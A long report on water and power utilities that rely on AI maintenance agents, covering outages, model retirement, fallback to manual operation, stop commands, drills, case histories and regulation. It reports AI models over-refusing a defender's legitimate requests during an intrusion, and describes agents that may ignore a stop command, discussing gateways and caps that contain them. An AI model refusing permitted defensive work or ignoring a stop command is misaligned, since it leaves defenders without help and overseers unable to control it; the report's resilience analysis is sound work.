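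The test uses past faults, which reflect the plant as it used to be, so an agent can score 38 out of 40 every week while its map of the pipework goes out of date. To catch that, somebody has to compare the agent's recent diagnoses with what technicians found on site.

Retirement is easier to see coming. Makers regularly withdraw old models to free computers for new ones, and in 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. That is more warning than an outage usually gives, but it is short for a plant. A utility that wanted to run each new model in advisory mode for six months would have to begin four months before the notice arrived, so it would be better to start testing a successor when it comes out.

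AI models are also retired repeatedly over the life of the equipment they maintain. If a developer supports each model for two years, a PLC that stays in service for 20 years will outlast ten models.

### Shutdowns, refusals and failed vendors

During a cyber attack, staff may disconnect the agent themselves because they fear an intruder has taken over its account or because they need to cut the plant's internet connection. The agent then stays offline until they can establish that it and its instructions are intact. How long that takes depends heavily on the quality of their records.

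An agent can also refuse requests while it is running normally. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, American models refused so many of Hugging Face's requests that it could not use them effectively to investigate. It had to rely on a Chinese model instead, according to the senators' letter. The safeguards were meant to stop attackers, but software often can't distinguish an attacker's question about a vulnerability from a defender's. A utility that expects its agent to help during an intrusion should test it with realistic requests beforehand.

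If a company that rents out computers for AI goes bankrupt, its service may not end abruptly. In *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026), an expert named McDonald said that the computers would not disappear, although a new owner might take control and would probably change the price. A small company that sells the agent itself may fail more abruptly, because its main assets may be a few engineers who understand the software, and they can leave in a week.

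Disputes over terms can end a service too. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) describes how the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude and Anthropic refused to let it be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A utility is unlikely to have the same dispute, but one that supplies a military base might have to consider whether its AI supplier is still acceptable.

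### When the emergency also cuts the link

A common-cause failure happens when one event disables several things that people expected to fail separately. A storm that brings down power lines can also break the cable to the control centre. A blackout can stop the mobile network once the batteries at its masts run out. In both cases, the operators have to handle the emergency without the agent.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose agent outages fill 1% of hours, and so do grid emergencies. That is about 88 hours a year of each. The share of hours in which both happen is

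P(both) = P(emergency) × P(agent lost, given an emergency)

If agent outages and emergencies each take up 1% of hours and are independent, a utility faces an emergency without its agent in 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of hours. That is less than one hour a year. If half of all emergencies also cut the agent's link for as long as they last, the share is at least 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%, because the agent may also fail for ordinary reasons during the other half. That is about 44 hours a year, 50 times as many.

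A utility can't tell from a vendor's overall availability figure whether an agent will be available when operators are short of time and people. An agent that is available 99% of the time overall may be available for only half of those hours.

The same formula can compare remedies. The table assumes that each cloud supplier also has its own random outages 1% of the time and that an on-site computer fails 2% of the time.

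| Arrangement | Emergency hours without an agent, per year |
|---|---|
| One cloud supplier, link never fails in emergencies | 0.9 |
| One cloud supplier, half of emergencies cut the link | 44 |
| Two cloud suppliers on the same link | 44 |
| Model on site, backup power always works | 1.8 |
| Model on site, backup power fails in one emergency in 20 | 6 |

The second supplier prevents nearly all ordinary outages but reduces outage time in emergencies by less than half an hour a year. The on-site computer fails twice as often as a cloud supplier, but it is far more reliable in emergencies, as long as the generator starts.

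A real utility would need its own value for the "half". It could list its emergencies from the past ten years and check how often the internet connection stayed up during them. Ten or twenty events won't give a precise figure, but they should be enough to tell 5% from 50%.

### What each defence leaves uncovered

| Loss | Model on site | Second supplier | Pinned version | Contract terms | Escrow |
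|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's outage | Yes | Usually | No | No | No |
| Blackout or cut link | With backup power | No | No | No | No |
| Loss of accuracy | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Model retired | Yes | Yes | No | More notice | Rarely |
| Security shutdown | Rarely | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Vendor failure | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Slowly |
| Government order | Mostly | Sometimes | No | No | No |

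An open-weight model is a trained model that its maker publishes for others to run. Köhle and colleagues ran theirs on a single workstation, so the hardware need not be a great obstacle. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a maker loses control of the copies once it has published a model, but adds that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. An order like the one in June would have had little effect on a copy already running in a substation, but a later order might make the next version harder to get.

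The drawbacks are weaker reasoning, at least for the same money, and more work for the utility. Many of the cheap and widely available models are Chinese, and the senators warn of espionage and other supply-chain risks. Running the model on a computer with no internet connection reduces the risk of espionage but not of hidden flaws. The computer also needs upkeep. Office computers last only a few years, so a neglected one will become another legacy system.

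A second supplier helps only if it is independent of the first. Two vendors may rent the same cloud or build on the same model without advertising it. They may also answer to the same government. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. A utility outside the United States might want at least one supplier, or an open-weight model, that a US order can't reach.

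The second model needs testing too, because it may respond differently to the same instructions. Gartner advises companies not to rely on a vendor's automatic substitute and to pause any work that can't tolerate lower quality or different behaviour. For a plant, that could mean letting the substitute search manuals and write reports but not change setpoints. Running the 40 recorded faults through the second model every month would show whether it should be given more authority.

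Pinning an agent to a fixed version of its model prevents an unannounced replacement, but only until the maker retires that version. Pinning may also not cover the software around the model. Fable 5 kept its name when it returned in July, but the new classifier blocked some requests that the model had previously answered.

Contracts mostly determine who pays when a utility loses its agent. According to Mishcon de Reya, most agreements with AI providers let the provider suspend service to comply with regulations. Gartner adds that most were not written with a unilateral government suspension in mind, so a supplier may be entitled to stop service without compensating the customer. A utility can negotiate longer notice of retirement, a refund and a current copy of its own data, but no contract term will keep the agent running during a storm.

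In escrow, a third party holds a copy of the vendor's software and releases it to the customer if the vendor fails. This suits smaller vendors that connect a model to the plant, because their code and instructions would otherwise disappear with them. The maker of a leading model is unlikely to deposit the model itself, which is its most valuable property. Release may take weeks of argument over whether the vendor has failed, and an escrow agent has to obey government orders. The utility should have an engineer build a working agent from the deposited copy once a year. If the engineer needs the vendor's help, the copy will be of little use once the vendor is gone.

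For most utilities, a modest on-site model with backup power looks like the best addition to a cloud agent, because it covers the emergencies that a second supplier doesn't. But it would not help after an intrusion that left staff unsure whether they could trust any software on the site. They would have to switch off both agents and run the plant on its conventional controls or by hand.

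## Running the plant without the agent

A plant that loses its agent can fall back on conventional automation or on manual operation, in which people do the controllers' work themselves, such as starting pumps, moving valves and closing breakers.

Under conventional automation, the PLC still holds the pressure in the town's main at its setpoint, but a person has to choose that setpoint and notice if the sensor drifts. To run the pump by hand, somebody has to stand next to it day and night, watching the mechanical gauge and adjusting the pump's speed at the motor drive.

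An outage or a withdrawn model takes away only the agent, so conventional automation can usually run the plant. After an intrusion, staff may not trust the PLCs or the screens either and may have to work by hand. Some plants also have less conventional automation than their owners assume. The column at Yokkaichi, for example, runs partly by hand when its AI controller is off.

### Functions that should never need the agent

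Some safety equipment has to work the same way whether the agent is running correctly, making errors or switched off. This includes emergency stop buttons, interlocks, protective relays and the safety instrumented system. At a small water works, it may be little more than the pressure switch wired to the pump's starter. The agent should not supply any reading this equipment uses, and its account should not be able to change the equipment's limits. To check that the pressure switch works without the agent, a technician can disconnect the agent, apply a test pressure to the switch and confirm that the pump stops.

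An agent may sort the plant's alarms, but the original alarms should also reach the operator's screen by a path that doesn't run through the agent.

Some protective devices contain no software at all. Fairley's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* describes a test at Idaho National Laboratory in which remote signals wrecked a generator by throwing it out of step with the grid. Tim Roxey, a former grid-security official, has since built a small box to prevent this. It sits between the control system and the switches that feed a large machine, such as a city's water pump, and blocks any command that would put the machine out of step. The box has no network connection and can only be altered in person, so an agent can't disable it by mistake, and it keeps working after the agent is gone.

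### When to switch, and who decides

Operators lose time if they have to debate whether a problem is serious enough to switch off the agent. A utility can avoid this by writing down its triggers in advance, for example:

| What staff notice | What they do |
|---|---|
| The agent hasn't responded for ten minutes | Switch it off and use conventional automation |
| Its diagnosis contradicts a local gauge | Put it in advisory mode until somebody explains the difference |
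| It has made a change that matches no known job | Switch it off |
| Somebody may have broken into the network | Switch it off, disconnect the plant and check the equipment in person |
| An operator thinks something is wrong but can't say what | Put it in advisory mode |

The operator on shift should be able to order any of these steps alone, at any hour, without calling a manager or the vendor. A false alarm does little harm, since an hour without the agent might create about an hour of extra work for one person. The shift supervisor then decides how long the agent stays off, and security staff investigate if they suspect an intrusion. Switching the agent back on is rarely urgent, so both the supervisor and an engineer should have to agree to it.

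### Stopping work the agent has already started

Shutting down an agent doesn't necessarily cancel the work it has already scheduled or assigned to others. Suppose that at 2 pm the agent schedules a higher pressure setpoint for 6 pm, asks a second agent to open a bypass valve at 6 pm, and sends a contractor a work order to isolate the spare pump. If an operator shuts the agent down at 3 pm but nobody cancels those three jobs, the pressure will rise that evening with the bypass open and no spare pump available.

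Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a November 2026 column by Gleb Tsipursky, makes this point in its title. An agent's unfinished work may be in several places:

| Where work may be waiting | How staff stop it |
|---|---|
| The agent's own list of next steps | Shut down the agent |
| Other agents it has given tasks to | Shut them down and block their accounts |
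| Commands scheduled in SCADA | Cancel the schedule |
| Timers or new logic in a PLC | Compare the program with the last approved version |
| Work orders and messages to contractors | Telephone the contractor |

The most dependable place to stop new commands is the gateway that passes them to the equipment. It can reject commands from every agent's account, even if the agents ignore an order to stop. But it can't recall a command that has already reached SCADA or a PLC. If every task carries the number of the job that created it, staff can search for that number to find the ones that got through.

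Stopping a job halfway can also be dangerous. If a job closes one valve before it opens another, stopping between the two steps may leave the pump running against a closed pipe. The gateway should therefore list unfinished jobs for the operator, with a safe way to complete or reverse each one.

The stop command may also fail. Tsipursky (2026), in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, argues that operators of communications networks should test for this and cap what an agent can do before a person signs off. The cap limits the damage while staff look for another way to stop the agent. For example, an agent that makes a change every two minutes and ignores a stop command for half an hour will make 15 changes, but only five if the gateway blocks any more without a signature.

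### Checking the plant and its settings

People who take over suddenly may not know what the plant is doing, so they should find out before they change anything. One operator can stay at the screen while another walks round the equipment, starting with whatever could injure someone or cut off the supply. They compare the readings on the screen with mechanical gauges, valve positions and the gateway's log.

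After an intrusion, gauges matter more than the control system's screen because the system itself may be compromised. CISA's 2016 alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* tells owners to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process".

If the plant is stable, operators should usually leave its settings alone. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, and the security training organisation SANS, recommends stopping planned and unplanned changes while staff recover from an attack. If a setting is wrong, staff should restore the last approved configuration that fits the equipment now installed. The most recent backup may not fit, just as the town pump's old program did not fit its new sensor.

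Some settings make sense only while an agent is running. For example, moving "second pump running" from the alarm list to the event list may do no harm while an agent reads the event list, but the message needs to be an alarm again once the agent is off. An engineer could prepare and test a short list of replacement settings for operators to load whenever they switch the agent off.

### A staffing sum

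The plant then needs people to do the agent's work. In this illustrative example, the agent does 60 tasks a day that would take a person 25 minutes each, or 25 hours in total. The staff can spare 10 hours a day, so the backlog grows by 15 hours a day:

backlog = days without the agent × (hours of work per day − hours staff can spare)

| Time without the agent | Tasks waiting | Backlog |
|---|---|---|
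| 14 hours | 21 | 9 hours |
| 3 days | 108 | 45 hours |
| 7 days | 252 | 105 hours |
| 19 days | 684 | 285 hours |

The withdrawal of June 2026 lasted about nineteen days. After that long, the backlog would take one person seven weeks of full-time work to clear.

In 10 hours, the staff can do 24 of the day's 60 tasks. Whether this is dangerous depends on how many are urgent. If only 20 are urgent, such as tracing a fault or adjusting a chlorine dose, the plant can keep running while reports and drawings fall behind. If 30 are urgent, the staff will miss six on the first day. A utility should sort the tasks by urgency before it loses the agent and review the list after a week, because a bearing that can go seven days without grease may not be able to go 19.

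The 25-minute figure also depends on staff still knowing how to do the work. If they are out of practice and need 40 minutes, they can finish only 15 tasks a day, fewer than the 20 that are urgent. The backlog after 19 days would be 570 hours.

To close the original gap, the utility would need 105 more hours of work a week, or between two and three extra full-time people. It could arrange in advance to call back recent retirees or borrow staff from a neighbouring utility, but a neighbour that uses the same agent would probably need its own staff.

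### Bringing the agent back

The agent should return in advisory mode. Before that, staff need to know why it failed and which model version it now runs on, and they should test it on the recorded faults from its regular checks. They also have to tell the agent what people changed while it was out of service, or it may plan repairs for the plant as it was 19 days ago.

An agent that makes 60 proposals a day will produce 300 in five days of advisory mode. If people check them all carefully and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the agent makes fewer than one serious error per 100 proposals. That may be good enough for drafting work orders but not for changing PLC programs. Five days would be more than necessary after a brief outage in which nothing about the agent changed, but too short after a suspected intrusion or a change of model.

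The backlog creates pressure to move faster. If staff take five minutes to review each proposal, the day's new proposals use five of their 10 spare hours. Clearing the 285 hours of overdue work by hand in the remaining five hours a day would take 57 days. If the agent drafts the overdue tasks as well, staff need 57 hours to review them, which takes 12 days at the same pace. A manager may prefer to let the agent clear everything overnight without review, but hundreds of overdue jobs would then be its first unsupervised work since the failure.

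### Ukraine's power grid, December 2015

There is no public account of a utility running for weeks without an AI agent it had come to rely on. The closest evidence comes from companies that lost other kinds of automation to cyber attacks.

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. Using passwords they had probably stolen earlier, they took over the companies' control systems within half an hour of each other and opened breakers remotely. They then wiped computers, ruined devices that connected the substations to the control centres, and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. This account comes from CISA's report of interviews that a team from several US agencies held with staff at six organisations. The team couldn't examine the technical evidence itself, but the interviews and documents largely agreed.

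Crews drove to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, the attackers had disconnected 30 substations, starting at about 3:35 pm. According to SANS, all its customers had power again by 6:56 pm, and restoration at the three companies took between three and six hours.

The crews succeeded partly because the equipment was old. E&E News reports that the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era. Suzanne Spaulding, then a senior US security official, credited people who got into trucks and "knew where to go". Fairley attributes the quick recovery to the grid's relatively limited automation.

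The repair was also fairly simple. The attackers had caused the outage by opening breakers, so crews mostly had to find the open ones and close them, which takes less diagnosis than fixing a drifting sensor. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, add that the day was unusually mild and that people in the region were used to power cuts. In a colder week, with less prepared customers, a utility would have had less time to restore power.

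Returning to normal took much longer than restoring the power. When CISA issued its alert two months later, all three companies were still running with constraints. Sobczak and Behr report that the worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks. SANS notes that a distribution grid can keep supplying power without SCADA as long as nothing disturbs it, but with more risk. The same would probably be true of a grid that lost only its agent.

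### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro lost its office computers on 19 March 2019, when ransomware encrypted files on thousands of machines. The attack affected all 35,000 employees in 40 countries, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019), an article published by Microsoft, which helped with the recovery. Norsk Hydro shut down its network to stop the ransomware from spreading and refused to pay the ransom.

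The attack did not directly affect the factories' control systems. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, based on interviews with two of the company's executives, explains that most factories could therefore keep running, but not for long, because they had lost their customer lists and order books. Staff searched wastepaper baskets for printed customer data. A plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium ran almost as normal because its sales manager distrusted the computers and printed out all the orders every Monday.

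Another plant got old computers out of storage and used them to print order forms, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. Its salespeople, who had no working computers of their own, put on safety gear and carried the orders to the factory floor.

Some plants also had to run machines by hand, and this part of the case most closely resembles an agent's long-term effect on skills. Halvor Molland, a senior vice-president, recalled that automation had gone so far on some machines that "nobody in the workforce had experience of running them manually". Retired employees came back and offered to help. Briggs describes retirees who also remembered the old paper system. Molland would not go as far as the newspapers that said pensioners had saved the company, but he concluded that the company had removed "a few too many buttons" and that it made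 sense to put some manual controls back.

Output recovered unevenly. The 27 March figures come from a company notice in finanzen.at's *Norsk Hydro ASA Aktie*, the 28 March figures from Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28*, and the April figures from Argus Media's *Outage at Hydro Norwegian aluminium plant* (2019).

| Date | Part of the company | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Building Systems, a unit of Extruded Solutions | About 20% of capacity |
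| 27 March | Extruded Solutions as a whole | 70–80% |
| 28 March | Primary metal and rolled products | Normal, with more manual work |
| Early April | Extrusion in Europe and North America, and precision tubing | 85% on average |

"Normal" output took much more labour than usual. Hydro's later summary, *Cyber attack*, attributes it to "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures". Molland compared the experience to throwing away every computer and phone and trying to keep going for six to eight weeks. The company initially estimated the first-quarter cost at 400–450 million Norwegian kroner, and its documented losses eventually passed 800 million.

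The company's hydropower stations escaped the attack because Norwegian rules require their systems to be separate from its main computer network. The company had also practised plans for a cyber attack, although not for one this large. It was also lucky that its retirees were still alive, healthy and willing to return. If a plant hands a job to an agent in 2026, the people who used to do that job may be available to help for another 10 or 20 years, but not for the whole life of the plant's pipes.

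### Drills with the agent switched off

In an agent-off drill, staff run the plant or a simulator of it with the agent disabled. This tests whether operators can switch to manual control, which a written plan can't show. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), which examines the attack on Norsk Hydro, recommends training in manual operation, with practice at handling loss of control and loss of view. In a loss of control, operators can see what the plant is doing but can't command it. In a loss of view, they can't see what it is doing.

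A useful measure is the time to stable control without the agent. At the water works, this could be the time from the start of the drill until the pressure settles between 4.8 and 5.2 bar and stays there for half an hour. A drill might go like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The supervisor disables the agent without warning the crew |
| 10:03 | The crew blocks the last pending task |
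| 10:20 | They finish checking the pumps and valves |
| 10:35 | The pressure settles within its limits |
| 11:05 | It has stayed there for half an hour |

The time to stable control is 35 minutes. Whether this is fast enough depends on how long the utility has before customers or equipment come to harm. A town with a day's water in its reservoir has plenty of time. If a chemical reactor would overheat in ten minutes, 35 minutes is too slow, and the crew should practise shutting it down instead.

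A half-hour drill in which nothing goes wrong tests only part of the work. The supervisor should add a fault, such as a false pressure reading, because diagnosis is the skill the crew is most likely to have lost. Each crew needs its own drill, since a good result from the most experienced crew is weak evidence of how the others would do.

Crews can start by discussing the plan, then practice on a simulator, and then run the real plant on a quiet day. During a live drill, the agent could keep running without permission to act and show its warnings only to the supervisor, who could end the drill if the agent detected something dangerous.

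### From two hours to 72

The North American power grid already has a rule for a similar problem. NERC's EOP-008 standard, *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, requires the organisations that run the high-voltage grid to have a backup for their main control centre and to be able to bring it into full operation within two hours. Once a year they must test how long the switch takes and run on the backup for at least two continuous hours.

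Much of the standard would also suit a plan for losing an agent. The operating plan must state who may decide to switch to the backup, what staff do during the change and whom they must notify. It must also say how to keep the backup consistent with the main centre, and a copy of the plan must be available at both sites. If any part of the plan changes, the organisation has 60 days to update it. NERC treats a test shorter than half an hour as being as serious a failure as not testing.

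But EOP-008 tests a move from one control centre to another that has the same kinds of screens and software. An organisation can comply without anyone operating a breaker by hand. The standard also forbids the two centres from depending on each other, but that rule doesn't mention shared dependencies, such as a single cloud-based agent. A utility that adapts the rule should also require the backup to work without the agent.

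A two-hour test is too short to reveal a staff shortage. In the staffing example, the backlog after two hours is 75 minutes, which nobody would notice. A more demanding proposal would require an institution to be able to run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with the staff it has that week. Three days cover nine eight-hour shifts, including three nights, so the test would expose poor handovers and a rota that depends on one experienced person.

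No evidence shows that 72 hours is the right length for the test. It would cover most cloud outages but not a 19-day withdrawal or the six to eight weeks at Norsk Hydro. After 72 hours, the backlog would be only 45 hours of work, which tired staff could clear with overtime. A utility could use the test to measure how long each task takes and how many can wait, then use those numbers in the staffing calculation to estimate what would happen over 19 days. It could sensibly start with a two-hour test, then try a full shift, before working up to 72 hours.

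### The case against keeping manual ability

Some plants already can't be run by hand. A protective relay has to act faster than a person can react, and a person couldn't keep correcting a pump several times a second for more than a few minutes. SANS warned that utilities more dependent on automation than Ukraine's might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand, as Ukraine's did.

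Distance and staffing make manual control harder for other operators. Marty Edwards, who led the US government's control-system security team, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a utility in one small region than for one spread across several states. Keeping one person at a site around the clock takes just over four full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and illness. A water company with 12 pumping stations would need about 50 people to run them all by hand. Tom Fanning, then head of the large US utility Southern Company, said the industry could run the grid manually because "we used to do it". But the industry employed people at substations then, and it would have to hire many such workers again.

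Drills cost money and can cause accidents. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, called pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyber defence "a step backward", and thought companies should concentrate on securing their newer technology. A second automated system may also do the job better than a person who last did it a year ago. Under EOP-008, the backup for a control centre is another control centre, which partly supports this view.

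That argument holds with the following illustrative figures. Five crews each do one live drill a year, and one drill in 200 interrupts the supply for four hours. The drills therefore interrupt the supply for an average of 0.1 hours a year. Once every five years, a serious fault happens while the agent is unavailable. Practised staff repair it in four hours and unpractised staff in 40, so the drills save 36 hours every five years, or 7.2 hours a year.

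| Backup | Service the drills save each year | Service they cost |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 7.2 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Second system that handles nine of these faults in ten | 0.7 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Second system that handles 99 in 100 | 0.07 hours | 0.1 hours |

Live drills do more harm than good when the plant has a very dependable second system, but only if that system keeps running in the emergency that disables the agent. After an intrusion, staff may trust neither the agent nor the second system. A simple device such as Roxey's box would still protect the equipment, but it can't keep the water flowing.

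Relying on a second system or a safe shutdown therefore makes the most sense where the process is too fast for people, or where stopping it harms only the owner. It makes the least sense for slow, essential jobs that a person can do with simple equipment, such as closing a breaker or starting a pump. Most plants have both kinds of job, so a utility could decide separately for each one. The company with 12 pumping stations might find that running three of them by hand would keep hospitals and most homes supplied. That would take about 13 people instead of 50.

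The choice also depends on whether the manual controls still exist. Kauffman's *The 'MacGyver Project'* describes US electricity companies' plans for operating the grid without its digital systems. The plans include keeping pistol-grip handles, the mechanical switches that let a worker at a substation open or close a circuit. If a contractor removes the handles during the next upgrade, the crew will have nothing to practise on.

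## What regulators require and who pays for standby skill

Utilities that keep their manual switches and train people to use them mostly do so by choice. Regulators have published detailed advice on AI in control systems, but there are few binding rules, and these focus on the AI system rather than on what staff can do without it.

### The advice of December 2025

The most specific advice is in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued jointly on 3 December 2025.

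The agencies name "skill erosion" as a risk of heavy reliance on AI. They want written procedures for staff to step in, and a failsafe that returns every process that uses AI to traditional automation or manual operation. They also want owners to decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before the plant stops using the system, and to cover AI failures in their emergency plans, including how to bypass or replace the system.

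The agencies are blunter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because the models can invent plausible answers. This would still let an agent search manuals or draft a work order. It is harder to tell whether a change such as the new sensor range at the town's pump counts as a safety decision, because it looks like routine configuration.

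Owners should log the AI's decisions under a separate identity. Before signing a contract, they should ask whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection, and insist that the operator can switch off its AI features. They should also consider whether a simpler, established technology would do the job.

CISA and its partners give less advice on how to keep people skilled. They say that human oversight "maintains human training", but approving an agent's diagnosis gives an operator little practice at making one. In their worked example, an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead succeeds if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and equipment effectiveness rises by 10%. A plant could meet all three targets while its technicians forgot how to diagnose the generator. The agencies also don't suggest how often staff should practise or how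 long a plant should be able to run on its failsafe.

The guidance states that all actions taken under it are voluntary. It could still gain force indirectly if a regulator copies a passage into a rule or an insurer asks whether the owner has followed it. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations is also advisory. NERC's binding standards, such as CIP-010 on configuration changes, don't require anyone to show that they can manage without AI.

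### New York starts counting

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission began an audit of how the state's gas, water and electric utilities use AI, as Walton reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026). Utilities must report twice a year. They must explain how they use AI and whether each model is generative or an older kind of machine learning, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due in 60 days, around mid-November.

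The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said AI had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools bring risks. National Grid, one of the state's large utilities, promised to supply the inventory and cited its existing policies on customer data and compliance.

An inventory is a modest requirement that would show regulators which utilities use agents, so they could ask useful questions about them. It would also show whether many utilities depend on the same model, which no single utility can see for itself. But the reported requirements concern the software, so a utility could describe an agent accurately every six months while the number of people able to do the agent's work fell from ten to one.

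Officials in neighbouring Connecticut have proposed going further. In October 2026 the state's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked the utilities regulator to open a review of AI use (Greenwich Free Press, *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI*). They want utilities to report each system's purpose and level of human oversight, and the review to cover the operation and maintenance of grids, power plants and water works. The petition itself placed no duty on the utilities. One reason to start with reporting, according to the petition, is that two of the state's utility companies have publicly mentioned using AI, but nobody outside them knows how much they use it.

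### Europe's rules for safety components

The European Union's AI Act is binding and sets its heaviest requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

For these systems, the Act's main duties bear on both the company that supplies the AI and the utility that uses it:

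| Subject | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Logging | The system records events automatically throughout its life |
| Keeping logs | Supplier and user each keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| Design for oversight | People can notice malfunctions, override the system and stop it safely |
| Overseers | The user assigns people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
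| Technical documents | The supplier keeps them for ten years after putting the system on the market |

The Act also requires suppliers to make overseers aware of automation bias. The students who had been warned about their diagnostic aid showed that awareness alone is a weak defence. Even an overseer who can stop an agent safely may be unable to run the pump afterwards.

Six months is also much shorter than the life of the equipment, and a plant needs to keep entries such as the one on the town's new pressure sensor for that whole time.

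These duties don't apply yet. Under the original Act, they would have begun in August 2026 for critical infrastructure, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), dated 8 July, amended it. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

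The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A supplier that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the European Parliament's researchers reported that the rest were still in development.

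### Which upkeep agents fall outside

Much depends on what counts as a "safety component". The original Act defines it as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Its preamble describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is a system for monitoring water pressure.

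Applied to the town's water works, those words might give the following results. They are interpretations, and no court has confirmed them.

| What the agent does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Searches manuals and drafts work orders | Outside |
| Plans repairs and orders parts | Probably outside |
| Adjusts the pressure setpoint to save electricity | Unclear |
| Watches the pressure and stops the pump before a main bursts | Probably high-risk |

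The third row is unclear. A bad setpoint could burst a main, which suggests that the agent is a safety component under the definition. But the preamble suggests that it isn't one, because the agent's purpose is to run the pump rather than protect it. An agent that takes over most of a plant's upkeep might therefore be exempt from duties that apply to a simple pressure monitor, even though the town depends on the agent far more.

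The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) give examples of systems that should and shouldn't count as high-risk. The Commission notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that, under the draft, human involvement doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Keeping an agent in advisory mode would therefore not be enough to avoid the high-risk duties.

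The original Act also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a person's assessment. It mostly does not apply to systems that were on the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A utility that bought an agent in 2026 might therefore stay outside the rules for years, or come under them after a large update.

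The 2026 amendment narrows the scope further. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* lists a tighter definition of "safety component" that takes effect on 2 August 2028, when the product rules begin. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that AI inside industrial machines will mostly come under the separate machinery regulation, because legislators thought applying both laws might create overlaps. A factory and a water works could then use similar agents under different laws.

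### What operators have to prove

Rules on operators' competence are much older than AI agents, and they deal directly with what people can do. They vary greatly between industries.

In North America, NERC's standard PER-003 requires the people who run the high-voltage grid in real time to hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam. To keep it under the programme's long-standing rules, they must complete 140 to 200 hours of approved training every three years, including at least 30 hours of simulation.

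A companion standard, PER-005, requires each organisation to list the real-time tasks that affect reliability, train its operators for them and verify at least once that each operator can do the tasks assigned to them. The organisation reviews the list every year. If an agent takes over a task, the organisation may remove that task from the list, and would then no longer have to check that operators can do it. Keeping the task on the list, with the words "without the agent" added, would close this unintended gap but would require some training time.

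US states certify water works operators under the Environmental Protection Agency's 1999 guidelines, which they follow to avoid losing part of their federal funding. The guidelines require a certificate for operating staff who make process-control decisions that affect public health. Operators must pass an examination to get the certificate and complete training to renew it at least every three years. A state could reasonably conclude that a certified person must be responsible for an agent's chlorine dose, since software can't hold a certificate. But an operator who passed the examination in 2015 and has approved the agent's doses ever since could hold a valid certificate without having calculated a dose for years.

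Nuclear licensing is the strictest of these systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor operator individually, after a written examination and an operating test. Operators then stay in continuous training, with an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. To keep an active licence, they must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours on shift under supervision before taking the controls again.

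The NRC's list of training exercises includes controlling the feedwater by hand during a startup, responding to a loss of electrical power, and handling a fault in an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction, so operators practise for the failure of their automation. The commission also requires systematic training for the technicians who maintain instruments and electrical equipment, so its rules cover upkeep as well as the control room. A presidential order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale by November 2026, so these long-standing details may have changed.

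| Rule | Who must show ability | Practice required | Does it require a test without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's PER-003 and PER-005 | Grid control-room operators | Training hours, including simulation | No |
| State water certificates | Staff who make process decisions | Training for renewal | No |
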